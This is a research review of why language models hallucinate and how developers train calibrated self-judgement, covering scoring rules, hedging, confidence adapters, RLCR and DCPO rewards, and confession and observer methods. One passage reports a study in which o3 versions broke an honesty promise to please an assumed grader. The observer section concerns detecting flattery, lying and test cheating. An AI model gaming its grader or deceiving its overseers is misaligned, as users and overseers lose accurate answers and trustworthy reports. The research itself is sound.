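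"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces false answers, such as made-up birthdays, to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will make up at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but developers often judge that training by tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

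On such a test wrong answers carry no penalty, so the best criterion is zero. In the example of 100 questions, a model that answers everything would score 55. One that answers only when it is at least 75% sure would score 35, even though it would give 5 wrong answers instead of 45. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing made-up facts.

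This explains why a model with good estimates might still guess. It does not prove that benchmarks cause real models to guess, since they could also guess because their estimates are poor. Kirichenko and colleagues found that appropriate refusals fell after a training stage that rewarded correct answers, which makes the explanation more plausible.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target *t* to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs

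*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

points. This is the earlier formula solved for the penalty. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3, and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.) Some exams for people already work this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine.

Stating the target matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. If a benchmark penalises errors by an undisclosed amount, a model that answers readily and one that often declines may each suit some uses, and their ranking depends on the penalty the designers happened to choose. When the target is in the instructions, one model can do well at every level by adjusting how confident it must be before answering, as Koriat and Goldsmith's students partly did. Researchers could test this by changing the target and checking whether the model's errors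 and refusals change as they should. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass such a test.

New scoring would change the reward for guessing, but it would not make a model better at estimating whether its answers are right. A model could follow the rule perfectly and still do badly on questions that mislead it, as people do on deceptive questions.

A model might also learn to do what its grader rewards rather than what serves the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what its grader rewarded, then gave them a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents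 said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A model with this tendency might say "I don't know" when it expects a penalty for errors and guess when it expects none, whatever the user needs. The experiment did not test this, since it was not about uncertainty.

### Wording that is surer than the answers

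Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) describe how people who are unsure control how precise their answer is, as well as whether they answer at all. Someone who cannot give the exact date of a birthday may still know that it is in autumn. But Ackerman notes that people would rather not answer than give an answer too broad to be useful.

Instead of declining, a speaker can also give the precise answer with a hedge, such as "possibly" or "I think". In the example of 100 questions, the person facing a penalty of 3 withheld 20 right answers. If they had hedged instead, they would have given those 20 answers and 40 wrong ones, all with a warning.

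Hedges are informative only if they appear on the answers a model is unsure of. Yona and colleagues measured this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) by comparing how decisively a model worded its answers with how consistent those answers were across repeated samples. The Gemini and GPT models of the time did poorly. Some prompts that asked for uncertainty produced hedges but reduced average decisiveness only slightly.

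*MetaFaith* found the same tendency a year later. Unless the instructions asked for uncertainty, models used decisive wording even when their internal confidence was low. When the instructions did ask for it, the models' hedging still did not reliably match their confidence. GPT-4o mini, prompted this way, gave a fully decisive answer about who produced the film *Yuva*, although its internal confidence was low. In another case its internal confidence was high, but its wording scored only 0.35 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

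One explanation is that models have a usable estimate of whether they are right but don't base their wording on it, perhaps because training has favoured a confident style. Another is that the estimate is not available to the model when it writes. Consistency can be measured only by comparing many answers, and a model writing one answer does not have access to the others. Kadavath and colleagues' models judged an answer more accurately when the prompt included several of their other answers, which suggests that lack of access is at least part of the problem.

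The two explanations call for different remedies. Changing what training rewards might be enough if the wording follows the wrong rule, but if the estimate is unavailable, the model must also learn to produce one. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that addresses both problems by giving more weight in training to responses where the model accurately judged its own performance.

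## Whether self-judgement has to be trained separately from knowledge

Models' wording often fails to match their confidence, and their confidence often fails to match the facts, so developers try to train models to judge themselves better. They can do this as part of teaching a model to answer, or they can do it separately. "Separately" can mean four things:

- A separate internal signal. Some pattern in the model's activity carries the judgement and differs from the patterns that produce the answer.
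- A separate training target. Developers train the model on whether it can answer, as well as on the answers.
- Separate parameters. The judgement has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- A separate output channel. The model gives its judgement in a report that earns its own reward, however good or bad the answer was.

A model can have one of these kinds of separation without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Kadavath and colleagues gave P(IK) its own training target but adjusted the whole network to produce it. A model could also write a separate report that draws on the same internal signal as its answer.

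### Teaching facts without teaching judgement

The best evidence for a separate training target comes from models that learn new facts after their original training. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they could answer a question correctly, before they answered it. Their score is

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)],

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the model gives to the two replies. A J near 1 means the model judges that it can answer, and a J near 0 means it judges that it can't. The team uses "feeling of knowing" only for this behaviour. They cite Koriat's accessibility model as their motivation, but they do not claim that their training reproduces the human process or that models feel anything.

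Seven open models were trained on the answers to trivia questions and tested on other trivia questions. The updated models were then trained to judge whether they could answer a question. AUROC measures how well J separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after learning facts | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after judgement training too |
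|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Every model became more accurate, but AUROC fell in six of the seven. The training changed which questions the models could answer but did not teach them anything about that change. Qwen2.5-7B more often judged that it could not answer questions it would have got right, while Qwen2.5-32B more often judged that it could answer questions it got wrong.

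Only Qwen2.5-3B had a large fall, however, losing nearly all its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. The two smallest models had almost none to begin with, and the other three falls were between 0.026 and 0.042, reported without margins of error. When the team instead added knowledge by writing 200 facts directly into a model's weights, its AUROC on those facts fell by a similarly small amount, from 0.594 to 0.553, while its accuracy on them rose from 3.5% to 64%.

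Judgement training more than made up for the falls, but it also raised AUROC in all seven models when they had learned no new facts. It did not always improve calibration. Before any training, Qwen2.5-14B judged that it could answer 50% of the questions it got wrong. After it learned facts and then judgement, that figure rose to 79%, even though its AUROC had improved. In two older Llama 2 models, AUROC stayed at 0.5 after judgement training. A training target for judgement seems useful, but it does not guarantee that a model will learn to judge.

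### Whether the judgement has its own signal

Fu and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that the judgement depends on. They corrupted the model's representation of the subject of a question, which disrupted its yes-or-no judgement. They then restored the original activity one layer at a time to see which layers repaired the judgement. Restoration had the strongest effect about two-thirds of the way through the network, and this held under six versions of the prompt. Earlier research with the same method had found that factual answers depend most on layers about one-third of the way through.

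The difference in depth is weak evidence for a separate signal, partly because the earlier research used other models. A model also has to convert what it has computed into "yes" or "no" shortly before it replies, so a late peak might appear for any yes-or-no question. All six prompts asked about the ability to answer, so they can't rule this out. The recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 appear well before the layers that retrieve facts, and late layers may just convert an early signal of this kind into a "yes" or "no".

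If J drew on a separate signal of correctness, it should stay low when the model is wrong. The team tested this with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to judge itself, using 1,149 questions it had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. J averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer, though only 31 questions were in the second group.

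Misleading context also affected J. Putting a false sentence about the topic before the question raised the average J from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy slipped from 40.8% to 39.7%. Unrelated words lowered J to 0.18 without making the answers any worse. The rise after a false sentence resembles Koriat's finding that students had a stronger feeling of knowing when they recalled more letters, including wrong ones. Even after judgement training, J still depended on the material that also goes into an answer.

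As a model wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, J moved towards 0 or 1, and the AUROC for predicting the model's own final "yes" or "no" rose. This shows the model settling on a verdict, but it doesn't measure how well J predicts whether the solution is right. A follow-up on 440 problems compared right solutions with wrong ones, and the AUROC rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.91 with the full reasoning. By that point the model had a complete solution to inspect, so the judgement was closer to retrospective confidence than to a feeling of knowing.

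### What models learn when they learn to judge themselves

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers tested the models on topics left out of training. The training target was the probability the original model gave the right option.

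Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers measured this confidence with a probe, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

They then asked what the trained score was following. Besides accuracy, they calculated output consistency from the probabilities the model gave to the options:

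consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a question offers four cities as the capital of Australia, and a model gives 94% to one of them and 2% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.79 whichever city it prefers. Its accuracy is 0.94 if that city is Canberra and 0.02 if it is Sydney.

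A score that follows consistency will therefore be high whether the model is consistently right or consistently wrong, so it will miss the errors that the model makes with confidence. After medical training, the score for one Qwen model had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency on new medical topics, compared with 0.81 with accuracy. Many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option received high scores.

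With arithmetic, the same model's score followed accuracy almost perfectly (0.99). But the topic left out of training was easy multiplication, and training had included harder multiplication and easy addition. On science or medicine questions, the arithmetic-trained models' scores went back to following consistency.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to gauge how concentrated their own answers were, which works for any question, and had also learned their track record on particular topics, which an outsider could learn by watching them. The models learned the first early in training and the second later. This explanation fits Moran and Whiting's finding that models' forecasts tend to reflect which questions are hard for everyone.

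Consistency is still a useful guide, because a competent model is usually consistent when it is right. The models may also have had few other signals to use. The researchers note that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that the two may be indistinguishable internally. They also moved the probe to the middle of the network to check whether it was just copying the final answer probabilities. The score still followed consistency, but most of its advantage on arithmetic disappeared. The network therefore seems to contain information about the consistency of its answers well before the output, but this is not information about whether those answers are true.

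In these ten models, a separate target and separate weights did not produce a general ability to detect errors. The models were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger models might have a better signal.

### One reward or two

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like the tests that reward guessing, it gives no credit for admitting doubt. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained a Qwen model this way and tracked its confidence on competition mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98, although it solved little more than 40% of the problems.

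The simplest remedy is to put confidence into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, its answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*². An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. So the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating that answer's chance honestly.

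The first *c* in the formula is essential. Without it, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with an honest confidence of 0.6, would lose 0.24 on average, while an answer the model knew to be wrong would lose nothing if the model stated a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They also tested a separate classifier, a second copy of the base model that they trained only to judge the first copy's answers. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

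| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and it beat the separate classifier, especially on unfamiliar tests. The researchers suggest that a single model can judge an answer using the same internal representations that produced it. Another possible explanation is that the RLCR-trained model writes out reasons for doubt before giving a confidence figure, and a further test supports this. When the team told the model to skip that step, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other tests, slightly worse than the classifier's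 in both cases. When the team trained on mathematics instead, the classifier had a higher AUROC on mathematics (0.78 compared with 0.67), but RLCR's was slightly higher on other tests.

Ma and colleagues object that a combined reward for correctness and calibration creates a conflict. Rewarding correctness reinforces the whole response, including its stated confidence. Since right answers tend to come with higher confidence, this reward also raises confidence, which an overconfident model needs to lower. Their method, DCPO, keeps one set of weights but splits the reward. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and the answer, and a calibration reward affects only the stated confidence. The target for that confidence combines whether the answer was right with the share of right answers among several attempts.

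Across five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Splitting the reward therefore seems to have helped accuracy much more than calibration. When the researchers merged the two rewards within DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error roughly doubled to 0.258. They attribute this to conflict between the two goals, but RLCR also combines them and its calibration error was only 0.139, so the problem may have been the way they merged these particular rewards.

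The loss in accuracy is also uncertain. Even the model trained only for correctness dropped from 60.4% to 57.4% accuracy when it had to output its confidence, so RLCR was less than a percentage point behind it when both had to do so. Damani's proof and Ma's objection can both be right, because the proof identifies which responses receive the highest reward, while the objection concerns how easily training reaches them.

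### Separate weights

Fu's team went further and gave knowledge and judgement their own adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers can train while leaving the original model unchanged. Their method has three stages:

1. The model answers each training question 32 times. Where an answer is wrong, the team replaces only the wrong words with the right ones, and trains the knowledge adapter on the answer alone. They save copies of the adapter along the way.
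2. They train the judgement adapter to predict whether the model could answer each question at the time of each saved copy. The right judgement for a question may be "no" early on and "yes" later, so the adapter cannot succeed just by memorising which questions are hard.
3. With reinforcement learning, the model practises reasoning briefly, judging whether it can answer, and then either answering or explaining what it lacks. A right answer to a question within its knowledge earns 2 points, and declining such a question loses 1. A wrong answer to a question beyond its knowledge loses 2, and a good explanation for declining earns half a point.

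The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 questions that were not used in training. A false "yes" means the model judged that it could answer a question it got wrong, and a false "no" means it judged that it could not answer a question it got right.

| | Accuracy | AUROC of J | False "yes", share of wrong answers | False "no", share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
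| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

Ordinary training on the same facts left the model with an accuracy of 54.6% and an AUROC of 0.519. This comparison makes the two-adapter method look slightly better than it should, since repeated runs of ordinary training with somewhat different settings gave an average AUROC of 0.627. EliCal, an existing method of training confidence, reached 0.810 on a model that had learned no new facts, though it reduced accuracy to 62.2%. After the model had learned the stage 1 facts, a lightly trained version of EliCal reached only 0.618. The two-adapter method is therefore most useful for keeping a model's self-judgement up to date as it learns new facts. When the team repeated the whole procedure with a second set of questions, the gain was small,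 from 0.629 to 0.647.

None of this shows that the judgement needed its own weights, because the team did not compare two adapters with a single adapter trained on the same facts and judgements. Their earlier experiment had already restored judgement by ordinary training, first on facts and then on judgement. The two adapters are also not independent in practice, because adding the judgement adapter changed the model's accuracy and the final stage rewards the judgement and the response together.

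Separate weights could still protect a model's answers, because a developer who can switch the judgement weights off does not have to find a safe training setting. In one experiment, judgement training left Llama-3.1-8B with only 8.6% of its answers exactly right. Halving the size of the training steps avoided most of the damage, leaving 73.5% exactly right.

The models in Yax's study could no longer answer questions at all with their judgement adapters switched on. The original model therefore has to answer and the altered one has to judge, which is closer to Damani's separate classifier than to one model that does both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses this separation to protect the answers. It puts an honest persona in an adapter that stays off while the main model answers, so training the persona cannot affect the answers. But the separation does not make the judgements reliable,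 since the adapters in Yax's study were also kept off during answering and still missed confident errors.

### A report with its own reward

In OpenAI's "confessions" method, from December 2025, the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate report on its own conduct. The researchers reward this report only for honesty, so a model that cut corners gets no reward for hiding it there. *Split Personality Training* points out that this training still adjusts the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory affect the answers.

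A successor, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026), adds an "observer" role to the usual user and assistant. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it, such as what it will do next or why it responded as it did. The researchers trained the observer on questions whose answers they could derive from the assistant's behaviour, then tested whether it could detect misconduct, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks.

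The observer's average AUROC was 0.907. The untrained assistant scored 0.776 when asked about its behaviour, and 0.877 after being trained to answer the same kinds of question about itself. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to answer these questions, and the separate role added less. The tests were about misconduct, not about whether answers were right, so an observer might do less well at reporting uncertainty.

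Giving a model a separate place to report on itself may achieve little without separate training. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) used a prompt to request a dedicated self-report, which the model wrote in the same response as its answer. The self-report repeated what was already in the answer.

### The case for and against separation

Developers keep updating their models, so they have good reason to train judgement repeatedly. Fu and colleagues taught a model facts in three rounds. A judgement adapter trained only after the first round fell from an AUROC of 0.798 to 0.754, while one retrained after each round stayed at about 0.80. The difference in false "yes" judgements was much larger. By the third round, the old adapter judged that the model could answer 75.2% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 19.5% for the retrained one. This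 supports giving judgement a separate training target that is updated as the model changes, but developers could train the same weights on both that target and the facts.

The main reason to reward self-judgement separately is that a model can gain by overstating its confidence if people or automated graders prefer answers that sound sure. RLCR shows that a combined reward can avoid this when the developers know the right answers. When they don't, a separate reward for the model's report of its confidence looks more attractive, but someone still has to decide whether an honest report is one that matches the facts or one that matches the model's own state.

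The argument against separation is that a judge needs the information that went into the answer. The observer experiment offers some support for this. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data about the assistant, reached average AUROCs of only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers conclude that sharing the assistant's weights gives the observer privileged access. The advantage is probably smaller than it appears from these scores, because a more capable outside model scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, without that training.

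Some of that information may be available without training. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to rate six things besides confidence after completing a task, including the effort it took and their ability to do it. Effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC, although choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain.

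Both approaches transfer poorly to new kinds of question. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and 0.21 on other tests. Fu's judgement training raised AUROC on three other sets of questions, but only by 0.04 to 0.07. Liu and colleagues list as an open question whether such metacognitive skills in language models are general or specific to a task. Developers cannot assume that self-judgement trained on trivia will work on medical questions, whether or not it has its own weights.

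A model can also report honestly through a second channel and still be wrong. If it can't distinguish a false belief from a true one, rewarding honesty doesn't teach it how. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital, for example, would not know it had an error to report.
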